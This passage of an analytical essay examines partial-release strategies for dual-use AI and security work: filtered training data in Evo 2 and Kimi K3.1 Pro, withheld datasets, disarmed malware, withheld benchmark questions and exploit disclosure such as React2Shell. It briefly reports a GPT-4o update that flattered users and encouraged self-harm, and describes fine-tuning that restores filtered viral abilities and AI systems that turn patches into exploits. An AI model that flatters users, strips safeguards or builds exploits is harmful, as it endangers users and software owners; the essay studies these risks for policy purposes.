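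The Arc Institute left some viruses out of Evo 2's training data but kept those that infect bacteria, known as bacteriophages or phages. Its *Evo 2: One Year Later* lists a working phage designed with AI among the project's successes, and such phages could help treat infections that resist antibiotics. For people who used the model as published, this division came close to a good balance between usefulness and safety. But the phage project relied on fine-tuning, and people can also fine-tune the model on the omitted viruses.

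Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested whether further training could undo the exclusion. They trained Evo 2 on sequences from 110 harmful viruses that infect humans, and it then predicted the sequences of other viruses better than the original model did. It also did better than a copy trained further on phages, so the improvement did not come from extra training alone.

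The retrained model could also pick out some variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape the immune system, although the extra training had not included that virus. It scored 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The retraining had therefore restored some of the missing ability, which carried over to a new virus, but a score of 0.6 is of little practical use.

A second group, Wei and colleagues (2025), suspected that the exclusion had been incomplete from the start. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, they tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 before and after further training, measuring how well it could predict viral sequences, the effects of mutations, and virulence (how severe a disease the virus causes). Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a post about this research, reports that harmful knowledge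 may persist in the model's inner layers and that common techniques can recover it. One possible explanation is that the genomes Evo 2 did learn from have a lot in common with the missing ones, so the model could work out part of what the filter removed.

Evo 2's exclusion looks weaker than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, though the tests are too different for a direct comparison. Part of the difference is probably that collecting good text about biological weapons takes experts and money, whereas many viral genomes are already in public databases. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, concludes that filtering in biology models slows or deters attackers rather than blocking them, because anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model on public data. It adds that general AI models can now help people remove such safeguards,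 so a lack of skill is less of a barrier than it used to be.

Both studies measured prediction, so neither shows that Evo 2 can produce a dangerous virus. A model can be fairly good at recognising viral sequences without being able to design a working virus.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Moonshot applied a similar idea to hacking. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro: Near the Frontier* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced this improvement to security material mixed into the general training data and to a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both for the public release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

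Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts to measure their effect. Its in-house test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The model had three attempts at each flaw and succeeded if it could make the target run code of its choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

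| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. K3 was already good at hacking for an open-weight model. It scored 32% on a different test of exploiting flaws, run by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, ahead of the model that had led the open-weight field in June 2026. Despite the missing data, a person who downloads K3.1 Pro gets a much better hacking tool than Moonshot had offered before.

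The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* had a much larger effect than Moonshot AI's, probably for two reasons. First, O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start of training. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training, so it began with whatever K3 had already learned about security. Second, hacking overlaps with programming. Someone who understands a program well enough to repair it can often see how to break it, and Moonshot wanted to keep the model's programming skills. Casper and colleagues list hacking among the subjects where nobody yet knows how well filtering can separate harmful skills from useful ones.

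AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot as saying that it did not want its open weights to advance what AI can do in hacking. Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The stated aim was modest, since it would have allowed the company to publish a very capable hacking model without any cuts, as long as closed models were better.

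DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is also an open model, so someone who wanted the strongest free hacking tool could choose it over K3.1 Pro. The cuts lowered K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 percentage points, but without them it would have beaten V4.1-Flash by only 4.8. As a rough estimate from this one test, the cuts therefore kept less than 5 points of new ability from anyone who could use either model.

By making the model worse at finding flaws, the cuts probably also make it less useful to defenders. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect their own software, especially old code that rarely gets a security review. Shevlane's argument applies fairly well here, because the useful skill and the harmful one are largely the same.

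Moonshot may have had another reason for caution. AsiaOne reports that about a week before the announcement, China proposed export controls on AI tools for discovering software flaws. The proposal is very unlikely to have caused the cuts, because they affected training that must have begun earlier, but the company might have expected such rules. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues complained that several leading developers mentioned filtering their data but did not say precisely what they removed or how well it worked.

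### Withdrawing a part after publication

Developers sometimes realize only after a release that they should have withheld something. In August 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice, a model that turns a written script into a long spoken conversation between several speakers. It withdrew the code in early September, explaining on the project's GitHub page that it had found people using the tool in ways that did not fit its stated purpose.

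The withdrawal left VibeVoice in much the same position as DialoGPT, except that VibeVoice's users could look for copies of the original code instead of having to find or write a substitute. Microsoft had never released the missing DialoGPT code, but it had published VibeVoice under a licence that let anyone copy and redistribute it. Copies of the code and weights that other people had already made stayed online after Microsoft removed its own.

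A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from every user. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI returned everyone to an earlier version. It could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

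Casper and colleagues acknowledge that removing the official copy can still make a model much harder to get. Many people will not look beyond the developer's page, and some will not trust a stranger's copy. Withdrawing VibeVoice probably discouraged casual newcomers more than the people whose behaviour had prompted the withdrawal, since they already had the tool.

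## Publishing a tool with toy data or disarmed samples

Some researchers publish working code but replace the real data with a toy dataset, a small set of synthetic or harmless examples. Anyone who runs the code can see that it works and follow the method from input to output. The resulting model will usually be poor, because it learned from a few hundred invented examples, while the original learned from thousands of real ones. The user often cannot check the main result either. If the researchers report 94% accuracy on real data, a test on toy data will not show whether that figure is correct.

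Shevlane's identity, in which a trained model is code plus data plus compute, also applies here. A small model needs so little compute that getting the data is nearly all the work, so the protection from a toy release depends mostly on how hard the real data is to get. That protection is close to zero if people can scrape the data, buy it or have a language model write it. It is much higher if only a few hospitals hold the records, or if only experts can label the examples with the correct answers. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018), a paper on malware (software made to do harm), points out that people can label text and images fairly quickly, often without training, while even a trained person can take a long time to decide whether a program is malicious.

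### What it costs to replace 200 toy examples

Suppose a research group builds a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to find social media posts by people struggling with debt. Charities could use it to offer help, and fraudsters to choose victims. The group trained it on 10,000 real posts but publishes the code with 200 invented ones.

We can estimate the cost of replacing the real data with a few assumptions. The posts are public and free to collect. If people label them, two people read each post, and each person takes 30 seconds per post and earns $15 an hour. If a language model labels them, it reads 300 tokens per post, including its instructions, and writes 10, at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. One person then checks 500 of the model's labels, also at 30 seconds each and $15 an hour.

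| | By hand | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling 10,000 posts | $2,500 | $10.50 |
| Checking 500 labels | No separate check | $62.50 |
| Total | $2,500 | $73 |
| Human working time | 167 hours | About 4 hours |

Most of the $73 pays for the human check, which a fraudster could skip. The difference in cost between labelling by hand and using the language model grows if posts about debt are rare. If only one post in a hundred is about debt, finding 5,000 of them means labelling 500,000 posts. That would cost $125,000 by hand but $525 with the language model, before any checking.

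The fraudster may not need to train a classifier. A current language model can sort posts directly, and a few of the toy examples would help by showing it what to look for. At the assumed prices this costs about $1 per thousand posts, so training a classifier is worthwhile only for someone who wants to search millions of posts.

The result is different when only experts can judge the answers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports spending of over $200,000 on 4,157 expert-written questions about dangerous knowledge, or at least $48 each. Writing a question takes longer than labelling a post, but at that price, 10,000 labels would cost $480,000. A language model would still do the labelling for a few dollars, but having experts check 500 of its labels would cost $24,000, and without that check the user would not know whether the labels were accurate.

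These are estimates of what it takes to get around a toy dataset. No study has measured whether toy data has ever deterred anyone. Such a study would be difficult because researchers would have to find people who wanted to misuse a tool and gave up when they saw that the data was missing.

### Synthetic data in the Algospeak study

Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, used only synthetic data and restricted access even to that. Algospeak is wording that people alter so that automatic moderation misses it but readers still understand it. The researchers wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19 and altered each with seven strategies at five levels of intensity, which gave 700 items. They then tested how well seven language models could detect the misinformation and, separately, restore the original words. For most strategies, detection got worse as more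 words were altered.

The group acknowledges that people who spread disinformation could use such findings as a guide. It therefore gives the full dataset, the prompts and the code only to approved researchers, and says it avoids publishing specific instructions for evading detection.

A reader can still repeat the experiment's design. The paper names the models, explains how the group built the items and scored the answers, and prints one statement at all five levels. Another group could write 20 new statements and test whether detection declines in the same way.

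But an outsider cannot recompute the published numbers, and some of them need checking. The main text reports a significant decline in detection for 42 of the 49 combinations of model and strategy, but the results table marks 45. For one strategy, the main text reports that altering 2.7 words on average got half the statements past GPT-4o-mini, while the appendix gives 3.7 for the same model and strategy. Neither discrepancy threatens the general conclusion. Both are probably slips that anyone with the data and code could resolve in minutes, but outsiders have to ask the group.

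The restriction probably hinders propagandists less. At one minute per item, a person could write 700 replacements in about 12 hours, and a language model would be much faster. A propagandist would also learn more from the published tables than from the withheld sentences, because the tables list, for every strategy and model, roughly how much alteration is needed to get half of the statements past the detector. The tables are an imperfect guide because Fillies and colleagues used language models in place of human readers, so it is uncertain how much of the altered text people would understand.

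Withholding the prompts and code is easier to defend because they would help someone test altered text in bulk, although a competent programmer could recreate them quickly.

### Measurements in place of malware

Malware researchers have a stronger reason to withhold their data, because it consists of programs that can damage the computers of the people who study them. So Anderson and Roth, who worked at the security company Endgame, published measurements of 1.1 million Windows files without the files themselves. These measurements, called features, include the size of a file, the Windows functions it uses and how often each byte value occurs in it. The features can't be run as programs, but they are enough to train a malware detector.

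Safety was only one reason for this choice. Copyright protects many harmless programs, so Anderson and Roth could not give them away. VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products, sells access to large numbers of files but forbids its customers to share them. Anderson and Roth also worried about sending malware to people who were not used to taking precautions.

The missing files rule out research on detectors that learn their own features from a program's raw bytes, because these can't be trained on precomputed features. Anderson and Roth partly made up for this by publishing their feature-extraction code, which others can run on their own files. *RawMal-TF* (2025) applied the code to its own malware collection. *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection* (2026) still uses a version of Anderson and Roth's dataset.

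Anderson and Roth also published a hash of every file, the same kind of short fingerprint that the Partnership on AI suggested for unpublished papers. Someone with access to a large malware collection can use a hash to find the original file there. *RS-Del* (2023) describes doing this for a different dataset whose creators had withheld the raw files. The malicious programs were easier to recover than the harmless ones. The researchers found the malicious programs in VirusShare, a public malware repository, but for the harmless programs they had to substitute files from a virtual machine, which they assumed were safe.

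*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), the successor to EMBER, describes more than 3.2 million files collected between September 2023 and December 2024. It again withholds the original files, but comes with code that downloads them from VirusTotal for anyone with an access key. According to Anderson and Roth, downloading on a large scale requires a paid subscription, so recovering the full set depends on being able to pay.

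That price is a bigger problem for researchers than for criminals, because training a good detector takes hundreds of thousands of files or more, while an attacker needs only one that works. Joyce and colleagues note that an independent researcher may not be able to afford a commercial supply of malware.

The malicious files in the original EMBER would have been of little use to an attacker anyway. Anderson and Roth labelled a file malicious only if more than 40 antivirus companies had flagged it, so most computers with antivirus software would probably have blocked it. The newer dataset is a little more sensitive because it includes 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal missed at first, though several products could detect them by the time Joyce and colleagues labelled them.

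### Disarmed malware

The security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs went further in December 2020 and released the malware itself. *SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020) describes their dataset of nearly 20 million Windows files, about half of them malicious. The companies published features for almost all of the files and 9,919,251 complete malware files, which they had disarmed by changing two values in each file's header so that it would not run.

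Disarming preserves nearly everything that a researcher can learn from a program without running it. *Binary-30K* (2025), for example, added 365 of the disarmed files to a new dataset for that kind of study. A researcher who wants to see what the malware does when it runs, such as which files it changes or which servers it contacts, has to get a working copy somewhere else.

Harang and Rudd withheld the harmless files because of concerns about intellectual property. Anyone could therefore download almost ten million pieces of malware but none of the ordinary programs in the collection. A detector must also be trained on harmless software, and Harang and Rudd admit that withholding it makes direct comparisons between detectors harder. A researcher with a new way of reading raw files can measure how much of the malware it catches, but needs another source of harmless programs to measure false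 alarms.

Attackers could repair the files, but Sophos AI argued in its announcement, *Sophos-ReversingLabs (SOREL) 20 Million sample malware dataset* (2020), that this would take "knowledge, skill, and time", and that attackers have easier, faster and cheaper ways to get malware. It acknowledged that a skilled attacker might still learn something from the files. Sophos AI also expected the malware to be of little use even if repaired, because it had been in circulation for some time and its control servers had probably gone offline. It expected most antivirus products to recognise the malware, and the published hashes to help the others detect it.

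The argument that attackers have easier sources of malware is the most convincing part of this reply, and VirusShare supports it. But if attackers can easily get working malware elsewhere, disarming these files does very little to stop them, however difficult the repair is. Sophos AI gives no figures for that difficulty, and no study has measured how many people tried to repair the files or gave up. Harang and Rudd also documented the change they made, so the protection does not depend on secrecy.

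Disarming makes more sense as protection for researchers. Sophos AI says its purpose is to prevent "accidental execution", which doesn't require it to withstand a determined attacker. A student who double-clicks a disarmed sample by mistake will not infect the university's network. Disarming also helps with the risk Anderson and Roth mentioned, that malware will reach people who do not know how to handle it.

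### A tool with a weak model inside

A developer could also publish a complete security tool with a deliberately weak model inside it. A clear example is hard to find, but the closest is gym-malware, which Endgame published in 2017. It trains an AI agent to alter malware so that a detector no longer recognises it, and it includes a detector for the agent to practise against.

That detector was weak by professional standards. *Evading Machine Learning Malware Detection* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2017) reports that the detector was trained on 100,000 files, whereas commercial detectors train on tens to hundreds of millions, according to Harang and Rudd. The detector scored 0.96 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

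However, Anderson and colleagues do not present the weakness as a safeguard. They describe their work as a proof of concept and warn that their setup probably produces better results than an attacker would get in practice, partly because the agent and the detector use the same features. Even so, the agent got only 16% of 200 test files past the detector, compared with 13% for random changes, so there was little for a safeguard to protect.

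The package also comes without malware. The instructions, Endgame's *Malware Env for OpenAI Gym* (2017), tell users to supply their own samples and include a download script for people with a VirusTotal key. As with EMBER2024, VirusTotal therefore largely decides who can have the files.

If Endgame had meant the weak detector as a barrier, it would have lasted only about nine months, until the company published EMBER with a free detector that scored over 0.999 on EMBER's test files. The two scores are not strictly comparable, since EMBER's files were fairly easy to classify, but anyone who wanted a stronger detector to practise against could now download one from Endgame.

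### Withheld test questions

The published WMDP benchmark, which O'Brien and colleagues used to test their filtered models, leaves out some questions because a public test of the most dangerous knowledge would have spread that knowledge. The benchmark was created as a public test of whether a language model knows things that would help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computer systems. AI companies already had such tests but kept them private, so outside researchers could not use them to develop safeguards.

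Li and colleagues dealt with this by writing questions about related subjects, such as an earlier step in dangerous research or one component of an attack. Specialists flagged questions that seemed too sensitive, and two further experts checked every biology and chemistry question. Lawyers helped assess the benchmark against US export controls.

This process removed 122 biology questions, which the group kept as a private test. The group gave both sets of questions to two language models before and after unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge from a model. On the public biology questions, unlearning reduced one model's score from 65.5% to 29.3%, slightly better than guessing. Both models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning.

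The public questions therefore seem a reasonable stand-in for the withheld ones, at least for these two models. Outsiders cannot check the comparison themselves, but they can do almost everything else, including measuring new models and comparing unlearning methods. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses the biology and computer security questions for that purpose.

This is probably the most successful of the releases described here, because the people who would misuse the missing part would struggle to replace it. Writing new questions requires knowing the sensitive biology, and someone who already knows it has nothing to gain from the questions. Money is not much of an obstacle, since 122 questions at $48 each would cost about $6,000. Researchers lose little because the public questions work nearly as well. The withheld set is also small, and making a weapon would take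 far more than the answers to 122 multiple-choice questions.

### Withheld molecules

Withheld outputs are much easier to replace when a computer produced them. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, uses AI to design drugs. The Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited it to speak about how people might misuse this technology. The company had never considered the question, so as an experiment it had its software search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them.

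*Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a 2022 commentary reproduced by Ekins, reports that the software produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours. These included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the software predicted to be more toxic. The company and its co-authors published the result and a general account of the experiment but withheld the list of structures and the details of the method, which they showed only to the journal's reviewers.

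Ekins, the company's chief executive, recalls that the Spiez Laboratory approved the text before submission. The editor and reviewers then cut more details from the paper, which its authors had already censored, and publication took five months.

The missing list would take far less time to regenerate. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the group needed only a bit of programming, open-source data and a 2015 Mac. The commentary says that similar software is freely available. Someone experienced in computational chemistry could probably produce a comparable list without seeing the original, but anyone else would have to learn the skill first. Withholding the structures mainly kept a finished list from people who could not have made one.

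The value of such a list is also uncertain. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer drug design, points out that nobody synthesised or tested any of the molecules. The experiment showed how easily people can redirect drug-design software, but the toxicity of the new molecules remains a prediction. von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, calls the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable and remarks that the world already has enough chemical weapons. An attacker would still have to make the substance, and a known nerve agent would be more likely to work than an untested molecule.

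The idea that drug-design software could do this was arguably more useful to an attacker than the structures, and the group deliberately published it as a warning. The warning reached many of the people it was meant for. In a set of slides, Ekins lists invitations from the White House and from chemical weapons experts in The Hague, and a call from the FBI. Newspapers and magazines around the world also covered the story, so people with worse intentions could read it. Ekins asks in the same slides whether the paper should have been published at all.

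## Announcing a software flaw without the exploit

People who find software flaws often face the question that Ekins asked about his toxic molecules, but their readers can usually act on the warning by installing the patch, switching the program off or watching for attacks. Attackers also read the announcement and may target any computer without the patch. Finders therefore often withhold the exploit for a while, even after a coordinated disclosure.

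### What each layer gives away

There are several places to stop between silence and a complete attack.

| What someone publishes | What defenders gain | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that a flaw exists | A reason to prepare | A reason to start looking |
| The affected product and versions | A list of systems to protect | A list of possible targets |
| The patch | The repair | The changed code, which points to the flaw |
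| A scanner that finds vulnerable systems | A way to find their own | A way to find everyone else's, and clues about the flaw |
| A PoC that crashes the program | Proof that the flaw is real, and a test of the patch | A reliable way to reach the flaw |
| A working exploit | A realistic test of their defences | The attack itself |

A tool that checks for a flaw can reveal more than it appears to. In October 2017 a group led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic announced ROCA, a flaw in a software library from the chipmaker Infineon. The library produced weak cryptographic keys, so an attacker who had only the public half of a key could work out the secret half. Estonia's national identity cards and many other products used the library. The group described the problem in general terms and released a tool that tests whether a key is weak, but didn't publish the attack until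 about two weeks later, in a conference paper.

Two cryptographers, Daniel J. Bernstein and Tanja Lange, rebuilt the attack from this limited announcement and described how in *Reconstructing ROCA* (2017). The testing tool gave them a valuable clue, because a program that recognises weak keys has to contain some description of what makes them weak. Few people have Bernstein and Lange's skill, so the missing paper may still have delayed most others. Withholding the tool as well would have been hard to justify, since key owners needed it to find out which keys to replace.

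A finder can also publish a working exploit but leave out a feature that would make it easier to use. In May 2019 Microsoft patched BlueKeep, a flaw in the remote desktop feature of older versions of Windows. Many people feared a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next on its own. In September the security company Rapid7 released a BlueKeep exploit for Metasploit, its free toolkit for testing defences. The exploit had no automatic targeting. By default it only checked whether a computer was vulnerable. To go further, a user had to enter details of the target by hand, and wrong details were likely to crash the machine.

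This inconvenienced careless users and made a worm harder to build, though only slightly harder for a competent programmer. In early November, about two months after the release, attackers used code from the Metasploit exploit to install software that mined cryptocurrency. Many of the computers they attacked crashed. No worm appeared, which may be partly because of the missing feature, but the exploit was also unreliable.

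### The patch as a partial release

A software maker can withhold the exploit, the scanner and most of the explanation, but it has to give users the patch. An attacker can then compare the old and new versions of the program and infer the flaw from the changes.

In the Anthropic report *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) measure how well AI models can exploit N-days, which are flaws that the software's maker has disclosed but some users have not yet patched. A zero-day, by contrast, is a flaw the maker does not yet know about. N-days cause a large share of the damage from software flaws because many users install patches late.

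Comparing the patched and unpatched versions of a program used to be slow work for specialists. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in networking equipment, appeared about two weeks after the patch. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. Withholding the exploit made good sense then, because most users had several weeks to install the patch before anyone rebuilt the exploit.

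Open-source software gives attackers a longer head start. Mozilla restricts access to its discussion of a Firefox security flaw and to the finder's proof-of-concept exploit, but it develops the browser in public, so the fix appears in the source code before users receive it. For the Firefox patches that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median delay was 19 days. Microsoft does not publish the Windows source code, so an attacker has to compare the compiled programs from before and after a fix, which is considerably harder.

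Developers can also make the comparison confusing by changing many things at once. React's developers may have tried this in December 2025.

### React2Shell

React is a free, widely used library for building websites. One of its features, Server Components, runs part of a site's code on the server. On 29 November 2025, the security researcher Lachlan Davidson reported a flaw in this feature to Meta, which offers rewards for such reports. An attacker could take control of a vulnerable server by sending it one specially written request, without logging in. The flaw, which Davidson and a friend named React2Shell, scored 10.0, the maximum, on the standard severity scale.

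Meta confirmed the report the next day, and the React team had a fix on 1 December. Over the next two days, the team worked with hosting companies and other software projects to test the fix and set up temporary protections. React (2025) published the fix and the announcement together on 3 December. It named the vulnerable versions and roughly which part of React was at fault, but said it would give further details only once the fix had reached everyone. Davidson (2025) was just as brief in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, a web page about the flaw, telling readers under the heading "How?" to wait for more details because "We're giving people time to patch".

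The patch was about 700 lines long. Miggo, a security company that tried to work out the flaw from the patch, found the repair among unrelated changes and general improvements. Miggo believes the React team did this on purpose to hide the flaw, and calls it smart. React's announcement does not mention any such plan, and programmers who find a serious flaw often tidy up the surrounding code too. Researchers at Miggo and at another security company, Datadog, spent time on a part of the patch that looked suspicious but did not lead them to the flaw.

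False proofs of concept (PoCs), many of them AI-generated, appeared within hours of the patch, while the real exploit was still being withheld. Miggo examined one and found that it attacked a server built with a weakness that real websites do not have. About a dozen other PoCs were copied from it. By the early hours of 4 December, Davidson was warning that publications and vulnerability databases had begun to cite such code.

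The false PoCs were a drawback of withholding the real one. A company that tested its servers with a false PoC would see nothing happen and might conclude that it was safe. Davidson could point out which PoCs were wrong but could not provide a correct one for comparison. Scanners from reputable companies did find unpatched servers, but they could not detect whether a hosting company's temporary protections were already shielding them. Davidson advised anyone in doubt to install the patch. This was the right advice, but it did little to help a company with thousands of servers decide where to start.

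Attackers started before they had a working PoC. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* describes scanning and attempted attacks within hours of the announcement, some from addresses linked to Asian hacking groups. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, also saw attempts within hours. Withholding the details may still have kept some attempts from succeeding. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers*, AWS found that many attackers were using public PoCs that do not work in practice. These false PoCs wasted the time of at least some attackers as well as defenders.

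The first genuine public PoC came from a researcher known as maple3142 on the afternoon of 4 December, about 30 hours after the announcement. Davidson released the original exploits several hours later, since there was no longer much to protect. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) reports that by 5 December Metasploit had an exploit, and the American cybersecurity agency CISA had added React2Shell to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use. By 8 December Rapid7's honeypots, decoy computers that record attacks, were receiving attempts that used the same technique as maple3142's PoC. The attackers had replaced its harmless demonstration with their own commands, for instance to install remote-control software.

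Baines's *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub* reports that by noon on 10 December VulnCheck, a company that reviews public exploits, had accepted 128 exploits from the code-sharing site GitHub and rejected 127. Nearly three-quarters of the 128 had at most one "star", GitHub's equivalent of a like. Almost everything VulnCheck saw before maple3142's proof of concept was useless. Most people were rewriting or extending an attack they had already seen, so the 128 exploits do not represent 128 independent reconstructions. As Tse and colleagues warned about open-weight models, one capable person who shares the result can spare everyone else the work.

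Some later versions were more dangerous than the original. One added a program that attackers use to keep control of a server without leaving files on its disk. Another version instead used the flaw to install a defence against it. People made both by building on public code, as critics and supporters of publishing proof-of-concept code would expect.

The number of attacks is hard to establish. Cloudflare's filters matched 582 million requests between 3 and 11 December, but several of the most common senders identified themselves as scanners from Assetnote, a security company whose tools defenders were using to check their own servers. Individual cases show the damage better. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from JPCERT/CC, the Japanese centre that coordinates responses to computer attacks, describes a victim that several attackers broke into within a short time.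 One of them defaced the victim's website.

Withholding the details delayed public exploit code by about 30 hours. A skilled attacker may have built a private exploit sooner, though Rapid7 wrote on 4 December that broad exploitation had not yet begun. The hosting companies' protections were in place from the start, and a company that treated the announcement as an emergency could patch its servers within the 30 hours, but the delay did not help companies that patch once a month.

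### Whether public exploit code leads to more attacks

The best-known attempt to measure how much public exploit code matters in general is *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, a 2021 study by the research firm Cyentia Institute and the security company Kenna Security. It covers flaws added to the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, between 2017 and 2020. Kenna supplied records of more than six billion vulnerabilities on 13 million computers and other devices at nearly 500 organisations, with each flaw counted once for every device that had it. The security company Fortinet and other sources supplied the data on attacks.

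When someone published exploit code before the maker had a patch, attacks began an average of 98 days earlier. Organisations also took longer to repair these flaws, an average of 63 days compared with 53. Among flaws that attackers used, those with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations.

Cyentia's figures also allow a rough comparison of how likely attackers were to use flaws with and without public exploit code. Such code existed for 6.5% of the flaws, attackers used 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. So attackers used about 20% of the flaws with public code but only about 2.6% of the others, a difference of nearly eight times. However, about two-thirds of the flaws that attackers used had no public exploit code, so attackers evidently write or buy a good deal of their own.

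These are all correlations, and public exploit code may not be the cause. Researchers like to write exploits for easily attacked flaws in popular software, and attackers prefer the same flaws. Sometimes the attack comes first, and a researcher who has studied it publishes the code. The slower repairs may also have a different cause, since finders sometimes publish early because a maker has ignored them, and such a maker is probably slow to produce patches.

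Some of the fifteenfold difference could also come from how attacks are detected. Security products detect many attacks by their signatures, which are patterns typical of a particular exploit. Public code makes signatures easier to write, so products may detect a larger share of the attacks on flaws with public code.

Better detection is also one of the main arguments for publishing. Defenders can study the exploit, write a signature for it and check that their products catch it. Cyentia tested part of this argument and found that signatures arrived later for flaws whose exploits came out before the patch. This is fairly good evidence against publishing before there is a patch, because even the supposed benefit did not appear. It is much weaker evidence about publishing after the patch, the choice Davidson faced.

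React2Shell gives more direct evidence of cause and effect. Rapid7's honeypots recorded attackers using the technique from a public proof of concept within four days of its release. Some of them might have found another way in without it, but the proof of concept made that unnecessary.

### How much of the public code works

Public PoCs are often in poor condition. In *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 470,921 PoC reports from 13 websites with the 234,982 flaws in the CVE list as of July 2024 and found no PoC for 78.9% of the flaws. The true share is probably lower, because fewer than one report in five gave a CVE number, and the researchers could not match the rest to a flaw.

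Caution explains only some of the gaps. Dang and colleagues mention that some finders withhold a proof-of-concept exploit to prevent abuse, but also that some people forget to enter the vulnerability's number and some websites have closed. More than 10,000 references in the US National Vulnerability Database lead to one site that nobody maintains any more.

The reports that do exist tend to be incomplete. Dang and colleagues checked them for key parts such as the affected version, the steps that trigger the flaw and a sign that the attempt has worked. The average report contained about 70% of these parts. The trigger steps appeared in 58% of reports, and the sign of success appeared in fewer than 1%.

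To find out how much this matters, the researchers asked people with at least three years of security experience to reproduce 150 flaws that had PoC reports. Using only the reports, they reproduced 42 (28%). When they could also use their own knowledge and any available tools, the total rose to 118 (79%). On average, PoCs written as code took about three hours and those written as instructions took five and a half, not counting the time to set up the vulnerable software.

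In 22 of the 32 failures, the team could not set up the vulnerable software, often because the old version was no longer available. This is a serious problem for a researcher studying a flaw from 2003, but less so for an attacker, who targets software that people still run. Missing information caused only eight of the failures. An incomplete PoC therefore delayed these experienced people by some hours but rarely stopped them. Most of the omissions were accidental, so a finder who deliberately removed the hardest part might do better.

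The team reproduced 76 of the flaws only after extra work. For 27 of these, it combined several reports about the same flaw. For the other 49, it used AI language models, mostly to fill in missing parts of a report, and in the remaining cases to diagnose errors or adapt old code to newer systems. The models included a version of GPT-4o, which was far from the best available by the time of the later experiments on patches.

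### How AI shortens the rebuilding

In *Can AI weaponize new CVEs in under 15 minutes?*, valmarelox describes a small 2025 project that tried to work without a human expert. The system takes a flaw's public description and patch and produces a working exploit. Each run took 10 to 15 minutes and cost about $1. Makers and researchers were adding about 130 flaws a day to the CVE list at the time, so a system that could handle all of them would cost about $130 a day.

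This system worked only with open-source packages and had produced ten working exploits by the time of publication. valmarelox does not say how many attempts failed, so each working exploit may have cost much more than the $1 per run. The system tested each exploit against a small application that an AI model had written for the purpose, which is a much easier target than a company's real website.

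An early version of the system had the same fault as the false React2Shell PoCs, in that it "exploited" a weakness it had added to the test application. To catch this, the project ran every exploit against the patched version too and threw out any that still worked, since a real exploit should fail once the flaw is gone. This check is automatic and takes few resources, and it would have exposed many of the false PoCs that confused people in December.

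Anthropic's tests, published in June 2026, were harder and more carefully documented. Xiao and colleagues gave several of the company's models 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs the programs on web pages. The models had neither internet access nor the finder's PoC. They first had to produce a crash that occurred in the old version but not in the patched one, then turn a crash into an exploit that could read a secret file the engine should not be able to reach.

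A second test used 21 patches for the Windows kernel. The models had no source code, so they had to work from the compiled programs. A full success meant starting as an ordinary user and ending with complete control of the computer. In both tests, each model had three attempts at every patch. The table compares Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, with the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.8.

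| | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
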